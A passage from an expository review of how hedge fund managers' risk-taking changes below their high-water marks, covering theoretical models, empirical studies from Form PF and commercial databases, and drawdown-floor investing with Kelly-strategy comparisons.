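| | X = 1 | Just above 0.8 | Just below 0.8 | X = 0.7 |
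|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals always 2% | 1.47 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Withdrawals rise to 10% below 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 0.99 |

This manager has an outside payoff of only 10% and would normally reduce his risk after every loss. Before the withdrawals begin, he is more cautious than he would be without them, because he wants to avoid triggering them. Once they begin, he has more exposure than he had at the mark. If the fund falls further, he cuts risk again as it approaches the termination point, here 0.6.

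The tripling is far larger than any increase an outside payoff can produce in the same model, but it depends on an abrupt change in investors' behaviour. If withdrawals sped up gradually, exposure would rise over a range of X, and the approaching termination point could cancel some or all of the increase.

### When a manager would rather quit

Drechsler finds that it is never worthwhile for a manager far below his mark to close the fund and open another with a new mark, if he can choose any exposure he likes and his outside payoff is proportional to the mark. Suppose he plans to quit at X = 0.7. He could instead plan to quit at 0.6 and take more risk at every ratio, which would bring him back to the mark sooner on average. The job would then be worth more to him at every ratio. The same argument applies to quitting at 0.6, and so on down to zero.

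The argument fails if something stops him from raising his risk. Investors may set a limit, lenders may refuse to lend more, or he may worry that a sudden increase will look like gambling. Drechsler gives an equation for the point at which a manager who is always at his limit should leave. With an extra return of 5%, a volatility of 20%, a δ of 0.2 and an outside payoff worth half the job at the mark, the manager quits at these points, provided investors have not dismissed him earlier:

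| Largest exposure allowed, times assets | Ratio to the mark at which he quits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.42 |

A manager with a mark of 130 and a risk limit of half the fund's assets would leave when the fund fell to about 103. A strict risk limit can therefore protect investors from gambling but also lead the manager to quit after an ordinary drawdown.

Just before he quits, this manager wants to take more risk than he can. At the point where he chooses to leave, a small further loss hardly hurts him, since he can take the outside payoff, while a small gain makes the job worth keeping. If investors set the termination point instead, he wants less risk near it, because he would lose a job he wanted to keep.

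This difference may explain why Hodder and Jackwerth found the opposite of de-risking. Their risk-averse manager chooses when to shut the fund, and she raises her risk as its value approaches that point, even with several years left. Similarly, Drechsler says in his summary of the published paper that when quitting is worthwhile at some point, the right to quit increases the risk a manager takes.

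### A management fee as a reward for survival

In Drechsler's model, a management fee takes money out of the fund just as a withdrawal does, which makes the manager less patient and raises his exposure. If investors cannot dismiss him, the increase is the same at every distance from the mark. If they can, the fee also gives him a reason for caution, because he would lose it if dismissed.

With the termination point set at 0.55, Drechsler compares management fees of 0%, 2% and 4% and finds that a higher fee leads the manager to take more risk near the mark and less near the termination point. The manager therefore cuts risk more steeply as the fund falls. If the stream of management fees is worth more to him than the outside payoff, he reduces his exposure to zero at the termination point.

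The management fee matters even more for a manager who doubts his strategy. Mu, Yan and Yang (2023), in *Robust risk choice under high-water mark contract*, gave Drechsler's manager a range of beliefs about the risky asset's average return and assumed that he guards against the worse ones. Without a management fee, doubt makes him take less risk near the mark but more near termination, likely because a job that pays only an uncertain performance fee is worth less to him, so he has less to protect. With a 2% fee, doubt makes him more cautious after losses too. Mu and colleagues conclude that when managers lose confidence, as in a crisis, those with the highest management fees would cut their positions most.

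### A fund with realistic borrowing

Most of the exposures in these examples are illustrations, but *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, by Lan, Wang and Yang, fits its model to data on real funds. It sets the strategy's extra return, its volatility and the termination point so that the model matches hedge funds' average exposure of 2.13 times assets and the variation between funds, and so that investors just break even after fees. The resulting values are an extra return of 1.22%, a volatility of 4.26% and a termination point of 0.685, so investors close the fund after a drawdown of 31.5%.

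The manager earns a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, cares only about his average payoff and receives nothing when the fund closes. His exposure is 3.18 at the mark, falls to about half that (1.63) after a 20% drawdown (X = 0.8), and is 1.03 at the termination point.

He is cautious because a dollar in the fund is worth more to him near termination than at the mark. An additional dollar adds 33 cents to the value of his future fees at the mark, but $1.46 at the termination point, where it can save his job. Near termination, a loss therefore hurts him more than an equal gain helps him, even though he does not dislike risk in itself. Three-quarters of his expected earnings come from the management fee, which he receives only as long as the fund survives.

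Lan and colleagues also limited exposure to four times assets and tried more lenient termination points. If investors wait until X falls to 0.5 to terminate, the manager takes the maximum exposure whenever X is above 0.67 and less below that. If they wait until 0.2, he wants more risk than the limit allows when X is between 0.48 and 1, and he drops below the maximum only when X falls below 0.27. A manager with a distant termination point can therefore take high risk near the mark and become cautious after a very large loss, which is the reverse of gambling for resurrection.

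In the next version of the model, the manager can close the fund and start another as often as he likes. The values are chosen so that he does this at X = 0.8 and the new fund has 75% of the old one's assets. His exposure is 4.0 at the mark, the most the limit allows, and 2.2 just before he restarts, against 1.63 without the option. With the option he takes more risk at both points, but he still cuts his risk by almost half as the fund falls.

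Letting investors leave whenever they like did reverse the pattern. In the basic version they stay until the fund reaches the termination point, although they would do better to leave at about X = 0.81, because below this ratio the cautious manager earns too little with their money to justify his fees. If they can leave, he has to keep the fund worth holding, and he can do that only by taking more risk in a profitable strategy. His exposure at the termination point is then 1.62 instead of 1.03, and over a range of low ratios it increases as the fund falls. At the mark it is almost unchanged. This manager takes more risk after losses because his investors want him to, so a rise in exposure below the mark does not always mean that a manager is gambling at his investors' expense.

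### A fund held in cash near the termination point

In Lan and colleagues' basic model, a manager about to lose the job still has an exposure of about 1, whereas Drechsler's manager with no outside payoff has none. The models differ in what happens to a fund that stops taking risk. In Drechsler's model, the mark adjusts for both interest and the fee, so a fund in cash can stay at the same ratio to its mark indefinitely. Lan and colleagues do not lower the mark for the fee, so a fund in cash falls by 2% a year relative to its mark and eventually crosses the termination point. The manager therefore has to keep some money in the strategy to have a chance of staying above that point.

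Braun and Roche use a third assumption in an extension of their model. They too leave the mark unchanged when the manager collects his fee, but they set the safe return high enough to cover both the fee and the yearly rise in the mark. A fund held entirely in the safe asset therefore recovers slowly. Investors close the fund only if it falls below the floor, so when it reaches the floor the manager puts everything into the safe asset and waits.

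Without a management fee, the manager in this model cuts his exposure steadily as the fund falls, and a higher floor reduces his exposure at every ratio of fund value to the high-water mark. With a fee, he may still cut exposure throughout the decline, or he may first increase it as the fund drops below the mark and then reduce it to zero at the floor. The second pattern occurs only with a large management fee and a low floor. In the simulations with the standard 2% fee, it appeared only when the floor was very low.

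The rising part of this hump is probably too small to notice. Exposure in the same model barely rose over the first 20% of a drawdown even without a threat of closure, and a floor gives the manager a reason to take less risk.

### Lenders and a fixed payday

Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their securities, can also force a fund to shrink, because they can demand repayment after a loss. Suppose a fund with 104 of its own money has borrowed another 104 and holds 208 in shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has 83.2 of its own and 187.2 in shares, so its exposure, the ratio of its shares to its own money, has risen from 2 to 2.25. A broker that allows no more than 2 will make it sell 20.8 of shares at the lower price.

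Buraschi, Kosowski and Sritrakul (2014), in *Incentives and Endogenous Risk Taking*, treat the manager's incentives as options. The performance fee is a call option that the manager holds. The investors' right to withdraw and the broker's right to force sales are put options that the manager has in effect sold, and they gain value when the fund falls. Volatility raises the value of the call, which benefits the manager, and of the puts, which hurts him, so his best exposure depends on how far the fund is from its mark.

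According to Braun and Roche, exposure in this model falls as the fund rises towards its mark and somewhat beyond it, then rises again. A manager slightly below the mark therefore takes more risk than one who has just reached it, even though lenders and investors can both punish him for a loss. The horizon is an important reason this result differs from Drechsler's. As Lan and colleagues point out, the manager in this model is paid once, at a fixed final date, and the mark does not move before then. A gain that takes him past the mark earns him a fee without raising the mark for the next fee.

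## What hedge funds below their high-water marks have done

Outsiders rarely see a hedge fund's exposure, so researchers judge its risk by its volatility, the standard deviation of its monthly returns. They also have to estimate its high-water mark from past returns. Most studies check whether volatility rose more in the second half of the year for funds that were below their marks at the end of June than for other funds. Under the models, volatility could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the manager's horizon and the threat of dismissal.

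### Large funds that report to the regulator

Andrews and Gadgil of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research used data from Form PF, a confidential report that large private funds must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, for their 2024 working paper, *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*. The sample has 10,274 fund-years (one fund in one year) from 2013 to 2022, and the median fund holds $1.1 billion.

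The estimated mark is the highest year-end value a fund has reached so far, starting from 1 and compounding its yearly returns after fees. In 37% of fund-years, the fund was below that value at the end of June. This method misses any peak from before the fund entered the data and ignores the separate marks of investors who joined later. It also groups a fund 1% below its mark with one 40% below, so it can't show whether managers take more or less risk as the loss grows.

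Over the second half of the year, the monthly volatility of funds below the mark rose by 0.1 percentage points more than that of other funds. Andrews and Gadgil put the difference at 0.2 points in their introduction, but their results section gives 0.1, which matches their regression table. The table's coefficient for funds above the mark is −0.001, which equals 0.1 percentage points because the data record the average volatility of 4% as 0.04. The table does show a gap of 0.2 points between the funds with the worst and the best returns in the first half of the year.

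An increase of 0.1 percentage points would take an average fund's monthly volatility from 4% to 4.1%, and its yearly volatility from about 13.9% to 14.2%. The estimate is statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly 0.2 points. It also compares funds within the same year, so the regression would give the same 0.1 if all funds became less volatile after a crisis and volatility fell slightly less for those below their high-water marks.

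The difference varies a lot from year to year. Funds below the mark raised volatility more than the others in seven of the ten years, by 0.8 points in 2022, 0.4 in 2017 and 0.3 in 2019. In the other four of those years, the difference was smaller or too uncertain to separate clearly from chance. In 2020, volatility rose by 0.3 points less at funds below the mark than at the others.

Markets can change a fund's measured risk without any decision by its manager. A fund that held falling shares in the first half of 2022 would have been below its high-water mark in June. If it kept the same shares and they became more volatile, its measured risk would have risen. The effect is largest, at 0.5 points, for funds that bet on company events such as mergers. It is about 0.3 points for credit funds, where the estimate is only marginally significant, and about 0.25 points for share funds, where it is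 much more certain. It is close to zero for funds that trade on price differences between related securities.

### Withdrawals, lenders and the manager's own money

Andrews and Gadgil also tested which funds react most. Their coefficients imply these differences between funds below and above the mark:

| Type of fund | Extra rise in monthly volatility below the mark |
|---|---|
| No investor can withdraw within 30 days | about 0 |
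| All investors can withdraw within 30 days | about 0.3 points |
| Manager has no money in the fund | about 0.3 points |
| Manager has money in the fund | about 0 |
| Fund does not borrow | about 0.2 points |
| Fund borrows | about 0.1 points |

In the median fund, no investor can withdraw within 30 days, so for at least half the sample the estimated effect of being below the mark is close to zero. The average effect of 0.1 comes mainly from funds whose investors can leave quickly. This agrees with the models in which faster withdrawals lead managers to take more risk. The effect is also stronger when the five largest investors own most of the fund, probably because losing one of them would do more damage.

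A manager with his own money in the fund shares the losses from a failed gamble. The data record only whether he has a stake, not its size, and managers had one in 73% of fund-years. Among the worst-performing fifth of funds, having a stake made no significant difference to how much volatility rose.

The difference between funds that borrow and those that don't is only marginally significant, and the amount of borrowing had no clear effect on how funds below the mark behaved. Still, the direction of the difference fits models in which lenders restrain managers, and it contradicts the idea that access to credit makes gambling easier.

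In most of the models, a manager raises risk by increasing his exposure. Andrews and Gadgil found no significant change in leverage (total positions divided by the fund's assets) among funds below their marks. The worst-performing fifth of funds raised leverage by about 0.1 relative to funds in the middle of the ranking, and average leverage was 5. They also traded less. Poor performers changed their asset mix more than good performers did, so part of their extra volatility may come from different investments rather than larger positions.

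### Smaller funds in voluntary databases

Most earlier researchers used commercial databases, to which funds report voluntarily. In 2001, Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and James Park studied hundreds of hedge funds and futures traders from one of these databases, TASS. They used a return of zero for the year as a stand-in for the high-water mark. They found that managers did not change their risk in response to a gain or loss in itself, but did respond to their ranking among other funds. Funds with high risk and poor rankings were more likely to close, and the researchers thought the threat of closure outweighed the temptation to take more risk to earn the fee.

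Aragon and Nanda reached a different result in 2012, using the method for estimating the mark that Andrews and Gadgil later adopted. Funds with poor returns took more risk afterwards, but the increase was smaller at funds with a high-water mark. Without a mark, the performance fee depends only on each year's gain. If a fund falls from 100 to 80 in one year and recovers to 100 in the next, a manager with a 20% fee earns 4 in the second year. With a mark he earns nothing, so a failed gamble costs him more.

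According to *Risking or Derisking* (Yin and Zhang, 2023), Aragon and Nanda found that falling from the top to the bottom of the ranking went with a rise in monthly volatility of 0.76 points at funds with incentive pay and 0.12 points at funds without it. Both figures are for changes in rank, so they don't show how volatility changes with a fund's distance from its high-water mark.

Clare and Motson (2009), in *Locking in the Profits or Putting It All on Black?*, examined how far funds were from their high-water marks, using 4,990 funds from TASS for 1994 to 2007. They calculated X, the ratio of each fund's value to its previous highest value. They reconstructed returns before fees, because a performance fee reduces a fund's gains above the mark and so makes its returns look less volatile. They then divided each fund's volatility after June by its volatility before, and compared the result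 with the median for funds with the same strategy.

Funds below the mark were slightly more likely to raise risk by more than the median, at an estimated 52 or so in 100 compared with 49 in 100 of the funds above it. The gap was larger among funds with below-median returns, at roughly 53 against 47. In 2005 the response to the mark was significant in the opposite direction.

Clare and Motson also divided the funds more finely and found that risk rose at funds between 5% above and 10% below their marks. It fell at funds further below, and the fall was statistically significant down to 20% below. This is consistent with managers gambling while their fees are within reach and becoming cautious as dismissal approaches. Both the rise and the fall were larger at small funds, which are more likely to close, although the differences in the first range were not significant.

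The pattern depends on the month of the test, however. With an April cut-off, funds more than 15% below the mark reduced their risk. With an August cut-off, funds at every distance below the mark raised it relative to the median. This statistical link to the mark appeared because more of the funds above it reduced their risk. Clare and Motson point out that the share of funds that were below the mark and raised risk fell from 15.8% to 15.2% of the sample, which counts against late-year gambling as the explanation.

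Holland, Kazemi and Li (2010), in *Compensation Options, Managerial Incentives, and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds*, analysed 6,419 fund-years from the CISDM database for 1994 to 2008. They used each fund's highest value in the previous three years as its high-water mark, and compared funds more than 10% below the mark with those within 10% of it. To adjust for market-wide volatility, they divided each fund's volatility by that of the S&P 500.

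In their simplest regression, small funds more than 10% below the mark raised their volatility by 0.21 times the index's volatility. If the index's volatility is 4.3% a month, the stock-market figure that Yin and Zhang give, the increase is about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate falls to about 0.4 points when the regression also includes the size of the fund's gain or loss in the first half of the year. The increase among larger funds was not statistically significant in the simplest regression.

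These effects are much larger than the 0.1 points at funds that file Form PF, but they still explain little of what any single fund does. Holland and colleagues calculated that the 0.21 is only 6.4% of a standard deviation, so other causes affect funds' volatility far more. The result was also no longer reliable when they counted funds as below the mark after a 5% fall instead of 10%. Unlike Clare and Motson, they found no increase in risk among funds that ranked below the median.

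### Twelve thousand funds on one scale

A fund has only twelve monthly returns a year, too few to trace its risk at every distance from the mark. In *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*, Jackwerth (2020) pooled about 721,000 monthly returns from 1994 to 2018 for some 12,000 funds, all with a high-water mark and a 20% performance fee. He divided each return by the fund's own volatility over the years it reported, so the scaled returns of a fund that never changed its risk would have a volatility of 1 at every distance.

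Jackwerth measured the distance to the mark in units of a fund's monthly volatility. A fund with a monthly volatility of 4% that is ten units below the mark is worth about 67% of it. The one-year models predict high risk just below the mark near the end of the year, then a sharp drop once the manager has secured his fee. Jackwerth found neither pattern, and risk was close to 1 almost everywhere, with a margin of error of about 1%.

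Funds far below their marks were the exception, taking more risk in October and, less clearly, in May. Jackwerth suggests that these managers gamble just before the audit on which their fee depends. In TASS, 62% of funds had their audit in December and 6% in June, so a gamble in October or May could succeed before the audit.

A few bad years could also have caused the October result. Most funds that fall far below their marks do so in a general crisis, and in Holland and colleagues' data, 56% of funds were more than 10% below their three-year high in 2008. Markets were exceptionally turbulent that October, the month after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, which could raise the October figure even if no manager gambled. Jackwerth estimated his margin of error by drawing new samples of funds, but almost any such sample would include October 2008.

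### Weaker returns and more closures

Volatility is only one thing that can change below the mark. In *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts*, Chakraborty and Ray (2008) used CISDM data on 8,752 funds and futures traders from 1990 to 2005 and measured distance below the mark as the gain needed to get back to it.

A fund that needed a 10% gain to return to its high-water mark earned 2.8 percentage points less over the next six months than a fund at its mark, after adjustments for risk and past returns. A fund that needed a 100% gain earned only about 0.07 points less than one that needed 10%, so nearly all of the shortfall appears close to the mark.

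Chakraborty and Ray attribute the weaker performance to managers making less effort, which for a hedge fund largely means spending less on talented staff. When bonuses look distant, good traders leave. They also suggest that managers with hard-to-value assets may choose when to report gains and prefer to do so when the fund is at its mark. Funds with more than $500 million showed the opposite pattern, doing 2.7 points better when they needed a 10% gain to reach their mark, perhaps because a large management fee lets them keep their staff through a bad period.

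The closure rate also rises fastest just below the mark. About 3% of funds at the mark stopped reporting within six months, compared with 12% in the group furthest below it. Within the first 10%, each percentage point of required gain raised the odds of closure by 7.9%, so a fund that needed 10% was about twice as likely to close as one at its mark. Beyond that, each point raised the odds by only 0.3%. Some funds stop reporting because they have done so well that they don't want new investors, but Chakraborty and Ray found similar results when they excluded funds whose assets were still growing.

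Chakraborty and Ray estimated that a fund that needed a 10% gain to reach its high-water mark had a monthly volatility 1.6 percentage points higher than a fund at its mark, sixteen times the difference at the Form PF funds. This estimate is probably too high, because Clare and Motson had shown that volatile funds end up further from their marks, in both directions, whatever their managers decide. When Chakraborty and Ray added a separate constant for each fund, which removes lasting differences between funds, the estimated effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. They argue that these constants absorb some of the true effect, and they report that the results hold when each fund's constant is estimated only from its past data.

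Yin and Zhang started from the manager's pay rather than the mark. Using TASS data on 3,062 funds from 1994 to 2015 and the model by Lan and colleagues, they calculated how much each manager could expect from future management fees, performance fees and his own investment in the fund. On average, management fees made up 39% of the total, performance fees 29% and the manager's investment 32%.

Managers took less risk when management fees made up a larger share of their total fees. Moving from the lowest tenth to the highest tenth of that share was associated with a fall of 0.24 percentage points in monthly volatility over the next year, from an average of 3.2%. The chance of closure was 5% lower. The manager of a fund below its mark can expect less in performance fees, which probably raises the share from management fees, so this effect would discourage gambling. Yin and Zhang also found that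 funds with a high-water mark were about as volatile as similar funds without one.

### New investors with a new mark

A manager below the mark can also look for new money, which has no past losses to make up. Chakraborty and Ray describe an unnamed but well-known hedge fund at a large investment bank. After heavy losses in August 2007, it was reportedly more than 30% below its high-water mark. Its employees saw little chance of a bonus and considered leaving, while investors worried that the team would break up and considered withdrawing.

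The fund offered a discount on new money, charging no management fee and a 10% performance fee instead of the usual 2% and 20%. Like any newcomers, these investors would start with their own high-water mark and pay the performance fee on their first gains.

Suppose the old investors' money was worth 70, with a high-water mark of 100, and newcomers added 30. The old money would have to gain 43% before the managers earned any performance fee on it. If the whole fund gained 10%, the new money would earn 3, and the managers would receive a performance fee of 10% of that, or 0.3. Without the newcomers, they would have earned no performance fee.

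The original investors stayed and the fund survived the immediate crisis, but it then lost more money and ended the year down 38%. We can't tell from this case whether the managers took more or less risk after the offer, but it shows that a manager far below his mark can attract new money by offering a lower mark while keeping the old investors. Most of the models leave out this option. Someone who estimates a single mark from the fund's returns will also greatly overestimate how far part of its money is from earning a fee.

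### Why the studies disagree

The researchers often sort the same fund into different groups. Suppose a fund ended 2018 at 130, fell to 104 in January 2019 and stayed there until the end of 2022. By June 2023 it has gained 5% and stands at 109.2:

| Study | Estimated mark | Position of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, Goetzmann and Park | A return of zero for the year | Above |
| Holland and colleagues | Highest value in three years: 104 | Above |
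| Andrews and Gadgil | Highest year-end value in the data: 130 | Below |
| Clare and Motson | Highest earlier value: 130 | 16% below |

If the fund entered the Form PF data only in 2020, Andrews and Gadgil would also place it above its mark. They can therefore count a manager who has waited four years for a performance fee as one who has just earned it. Such mistakes usually make the measured difference between the two groups smaller than the true one.

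The funds studied also differ. Those that report to commercial databases are mostly small, with a median of about $60 million in Yin and Zhang's sample, and they can stop reporting when they perform badly. The models predict the greatest caution just before a fund closes, when its returns are most likely to be missing. Jackwerth gives these missing returns as a possible reason he found no such caution. Funds also usually join a database after a good start and then add their earlier returns. Form PF avoids most of these problems, but Andrews and Gadgil leave out any year in which a fund has a missing month, so a failing fund's final months are likely to be missing from their sample too.

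A fund can also make its returns look smoother than they are. If it loses 8% in one month and nothing in the next, but reports a 4% loss in each, the two reported returns have no volatility. Managers who report voluntarily have more reason to smooth returns after losses, which would hide an increase in risk. Andrews and Gadgil expect less smoothing in confidential filings, and they adjust for changes in the correlation between each month's return and the previous month's.

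Volatility also tends to return to its normal level. In the Form PF data, if one fund's volatility is a point higher than another's in the first half of the year, the gap typically narrows by almost half a point in the second. If a fund's volatility was 2 points above average, it would be expected to fall by about 0.95 points, whatever the fund's distance from its high-water mark. That fall is more than nine times as large as the effect of the mark, so misestimating it by about a tenth could create or hide the whole effect.

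Clare and Motson's ratio has no such correction. A single month of extreme returns before June raises a fund's early volatility, and the ratio then falls when volatility returns to normal. Such a month is also likely to leave the fund far above or below its mark. This may be why they found that risk fell both at funds more than 10% below the mark and at those more than 15% above it.

Tests that compare risk in the first and second halves of the year can miss changes in risk-taking. If a manager raises risk only in October, the test averages that month with five ordinary ones. If he gambles in March and wins, he will be above his mark by June, and the test will count the gamble as part of his normal risk. Many funds also collect performance fees every quarter, so their managers may have no particular reason to change their risk in the middle of the year.

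### How large a change the data could show

An investor could hardly detect the average effect in a single fund. If a fund's true monthly volatility is 4%, an estimate from six monthly returns will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, thirteen times the 0.1-point effect that Andrews and Gadgil found. They could measure an effect that small only because they had thousands of fund-years of data.

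They warn that funds below their marks may add to market turmoil after a general loss. The average effect gives little support for this, because a rise of 0.1 points would increase typical volatility by only a fortieth even if every fund fell below its mark. In 2022 the difference was about a fifth of average volatility, which would matter for markets, but comparing funds within each year can't show whether hedge funds as a whole took more risk.

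Cuts as large as those in the models should be easier to detect. In Lan and colleagues' model, the manager halves his exposure after a 20% drawdown, which would lower a fund's score on Jackwerth's scale to about 0.5. Jackwerth found scores close to 1 for funds that far below their high-water marks, so the typical fund that kept reporting did not react this strongly. Funds that stopped reporting as they approached closure may have.

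## Drawdown limits and the risk they allow

The managers in Drechsler's model cut risk because they feared dismissal, and the size of the cut depended on what they could earn afterwards. A drawdown floor limits risk more directly, because it applies however the investor feels about the loss. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) works out how much risk an investor can take if she wants the fastest long-run growth but never wants her wealth to fall below a fraction α of its peak.

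### Cash up to the floor, risk with the rest

Grossman and Zhou's investor starts from her surplus, the amount by which her wealth W exceeds the floor of α times the running peak M. She keeps her risky investment proportional to this surplus. For the fastest long-run growth, she puts the whole surplus into a Kelly fund, meaning one that always follows the Kelly strategy, and holds the rest in cash. The share of her wealth in the Kelly fund is

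1 − α · M/W.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the account is at its peak of 130. The floor is 104, so she holds 104 in cash and 26 in the Kelly fund. If the fund loses half its value, she has 117, a drawdown of 10%:

| Fall in the Kelly fund | Cash | Kelly fund | Account | Drawdown | Share in the Kelly fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 26 | 130 | 0 | 20% |
| 25% | 104 | 19.5 | 123.5 | 5% | 15.8% |
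| 50% | 104 | 13 | 117 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 104 | 6.5 | 110.5 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 104 | 1.3 | 105.3 | 19% | 1.2% |

The investor moves no money between the fund and cash as the fund loses value. The share of her wealth in the fund falls because the fund shrinks while the cash does not. In the model she never reaches the floor, because the Kelly fund's value can get close to zero but not reach it.

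She does move money at a new high. If the fund gains 1% when the account is at its peak, the account rises by 0.26 and the floor by 0.208, so four-fifths of the gain has to go into cash. (These amounts leave out interest. In Grossman and Zhou's version the peak rises at the safe rate, so cash that earns interest keeps pace with the floor.)

At the peak, a gain of 1 in the account raises the surplus by only 0.2, because the floor rises too, while a loss of 1 lowers it by 1. Grossman and Zhou conclude that an investor at an all-time high can expect her risky investment to fall. Close to the floor, she can expect it to rise, because the floor doesn't move there and the risky asset gains on average. They conjecture that if many investors followed such a rule, their reluctance to take more risk at the top would create "resistance" as a market approached its record.

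### Building the account from one without a floor

Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the result to several assets by linking the account with a floor to one without. Later researchers do this with a formula known as the Azéma-Yor construction. Let X be the value of an account without a floor and X* its running peak, both starting at 1. The matching account with a floor is worth

α · (X*)^(1−α) + (1 − α) · X · (X*)^(−α).

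The first term is the cash and the second is the holding in the other account. The peak of the new account is (X*)^(1−α), and dividing by it gives the ratio of the new account to its own peak:

α + (1 − α) · X/X*.

The new account can't fall below α times its peak. Its drawdown is always 1 − α times the other account's, so a 95% fall in the Kelly fund becomes a 19% drawdown in the table.

Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, use the fact that every account that respects the drawdown floor can be built from exactly one account without a floor. Finding the best account with a floor therefore reduces to finding the best account without one, which is much easier. The construction doesn't require a particular model of prices.

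Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012) proved in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments* that the account built from the Kelly fund grows at 1 − α times the highest possible long-run rate, and that no other account with the same floor grows faster. With α at 0.8, the account grows at 20% of the maximum rate, so it has only doubled by the time the Kelly fund reaches 32 times its starting value.

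They also proved that the Kelly fund's own drawdowns repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 100%. If average returns and volatility never change, the fund's ratio to its peak is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a long period, so the fund spends half its time more than 50% below its peak. The drawdown of the account with the floor is then spread evenly between 0 and 20%, with an average of 10%, so the account's typical exposure is about 11% of Kelly.

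### What the guarantee costs

The Kelly strategy's drawdowns are the usual reason for taking less risk than it calls for, and the simplest way to do so is to hold a constant fraction of the Kelly exposure. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, has a section on the chance that a gambler is ever reduced to a fraction x of his starting money. If he holds c times the Kelly exposure and prices move without jumps, the chance is

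x^(2/c − 1).

At full Kelly, c is 1 and the chance of ever halving is 50%. At half Kelly it is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

The asset from the earlier examples has an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, so Kelly means an exposure of 1.25 times assets. Measured against the safe investment, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Account | Long-run growth above the safe rate, per year | Chance of ever falling to half the starting value | Average wait for the first 20% drawdown |
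|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 3.1% | 50% | 10 months |
| Half Kelly | 2.3% | 12.5% | 4 years |
| One-fifth of Kelly | 1.1% | 0.2% | 44 years |
| Floor at 80% of the peak | 0.6% | 0 | never |

The chance of halving is measured from the account's starting value, and the account moves further above that value as it grows. Each account without a floor is certain to fall to half of its running peak eventually, after an average of about 10 years at full Kelly and 70 years at half Kelly.

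The strategies in the last two rows have the same exposure at their peaks. The investor with one-fifth of Kelly keeps that exposure after a loss, so her wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster, but she has a 20% drawdown every few decades. That is probably a good trade for most people. The floor suits someone for whom a 20% drawdown would be a disaster, such as a fund that would lose all its investors.

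A drawdown limit reduces long-run growth because its floor rises with the account's peak. Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints*, show that a floor that doesn't depend on the account's peak does not reduce long-run growth. An investor with 100 and a fixed floor of 75 can keep 75 in cash permanently and put 25 into the Kelly fund. The 25 grows at the full Kelly rate and eventually becomes much larger than the cash.

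At 3.1% a year, however, the 25 takes 44 years on average to reach 100, and until then most of the account is usually cash. The long-run growth rate doesn't reflect what happens in any finite period, however long, so it makes the fixed floor look better than it is over an investor's lifetime. It is a better guide to a lifetime with a trailing floor, because that floor holds back growth again at every new high.

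### A floor as a change in risk aversion

The floor can also be combined with an ordinary dislike of risk. Cherny and Obłój's equivalence result is that an investor with relative risk aversion γ and a floor α has the same long-run growth rate of expected satisfaction as an investor with no floor and a risk aversion of

γ + α · (1 − γ).

Grossman and Zhou, and then Cvitanić and Karatzas, proved this for γ between 0 and 1, and Cvitanić and Karatzas also proved it for γ = 1. Cherny and Obłój extended the result to γ above 1, where most people fall, and to far more general markets, provided the problem without a floor has a finite solution.

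The floor pulls everyone towards a risk aversion of 1, but this is the risk aversion with which the investor treats her surplus. If γ is 3 and α is 0.8, she invests the surplus as someone with a risk aversion of 1.4 would invest all her wealth. The last two columns of the table give the certain extra return that she would accept in place of the investment:

| Own risk aversion | Risk aversion for the surplus | Exposure without a floor | Exposure at the peak with an 80% floor | Certain return, no floor | Certain return, 80% floor |
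|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.50 | 0.28 | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Without a floor, the boldest of these investors takes six times as much risk as the most cautious, but under the floor she takes only about one and a half times as much. A tight limit therefore removes most of the difference in how much risk investors take, and it is far worse for the bold investor than for the cautious one.

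The equivalence doesn't extend to the value of the investment or to the investor's behaviour. An investor with no floor and a risk aversion of 1.4 would always hold 89% of her assets in the risky asset, and she would value her investment as much as a guaranteed return of 2.2% a year, five times the figure in the last row. As Cherny and Obłój point out, the two investors follow different strategies, and the one without a floor may have drawdowns of any size.

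### The resemblance to a performance fee

Replacing α with the fee rate k turns this formula into the earlier one for the effective risk aversion of a long-horizon manager who earns a high-water-mark fee. Guasoni and Obloj describe his portfolio as matching that of an investor whose maximum drawdown is one minus the fee. A 20% fee thus corresponds to a very loose floor, at 20% of the peak.

At a new high, a drawdown floor and a high-water-mark fee both set aside part of the gain. The floor moves a fraction α of it into cash, and the fee moves a fraction k of it to the manager. Suppose a manager charges 20% of gains and saves every fee in cash. After many years, when his fund stands at its high-water mark of 104, he will have saved about 26. The fund and fees together are worth about 130, and however badly the fund then does, the total can't fall below about 26, or 20% of its peak.

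The floor in this arrangement protects the manager's savings. His investors have no floor, since he keeps a constant exposure in their fund and it can fall 90% below its mark. The exposure of the combined 130 does fall after a loss, as it would in an account with a floor, but only because the fund has become smaller relative to the banked fees. This reduction is not visible in the fund alone.

*Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments* (Guasoni, Muhle-Karbe and Xing, 2013) treats the fee as one of a class of contracts that pay the manager a power of the fund's value. A 20% fee corresponds to a power of 0.8. A power above 1 rewards success more than proportionally, but it leads a manager to take more risk only if his own risk aversion is below 1.

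### The same floor with a short horizon

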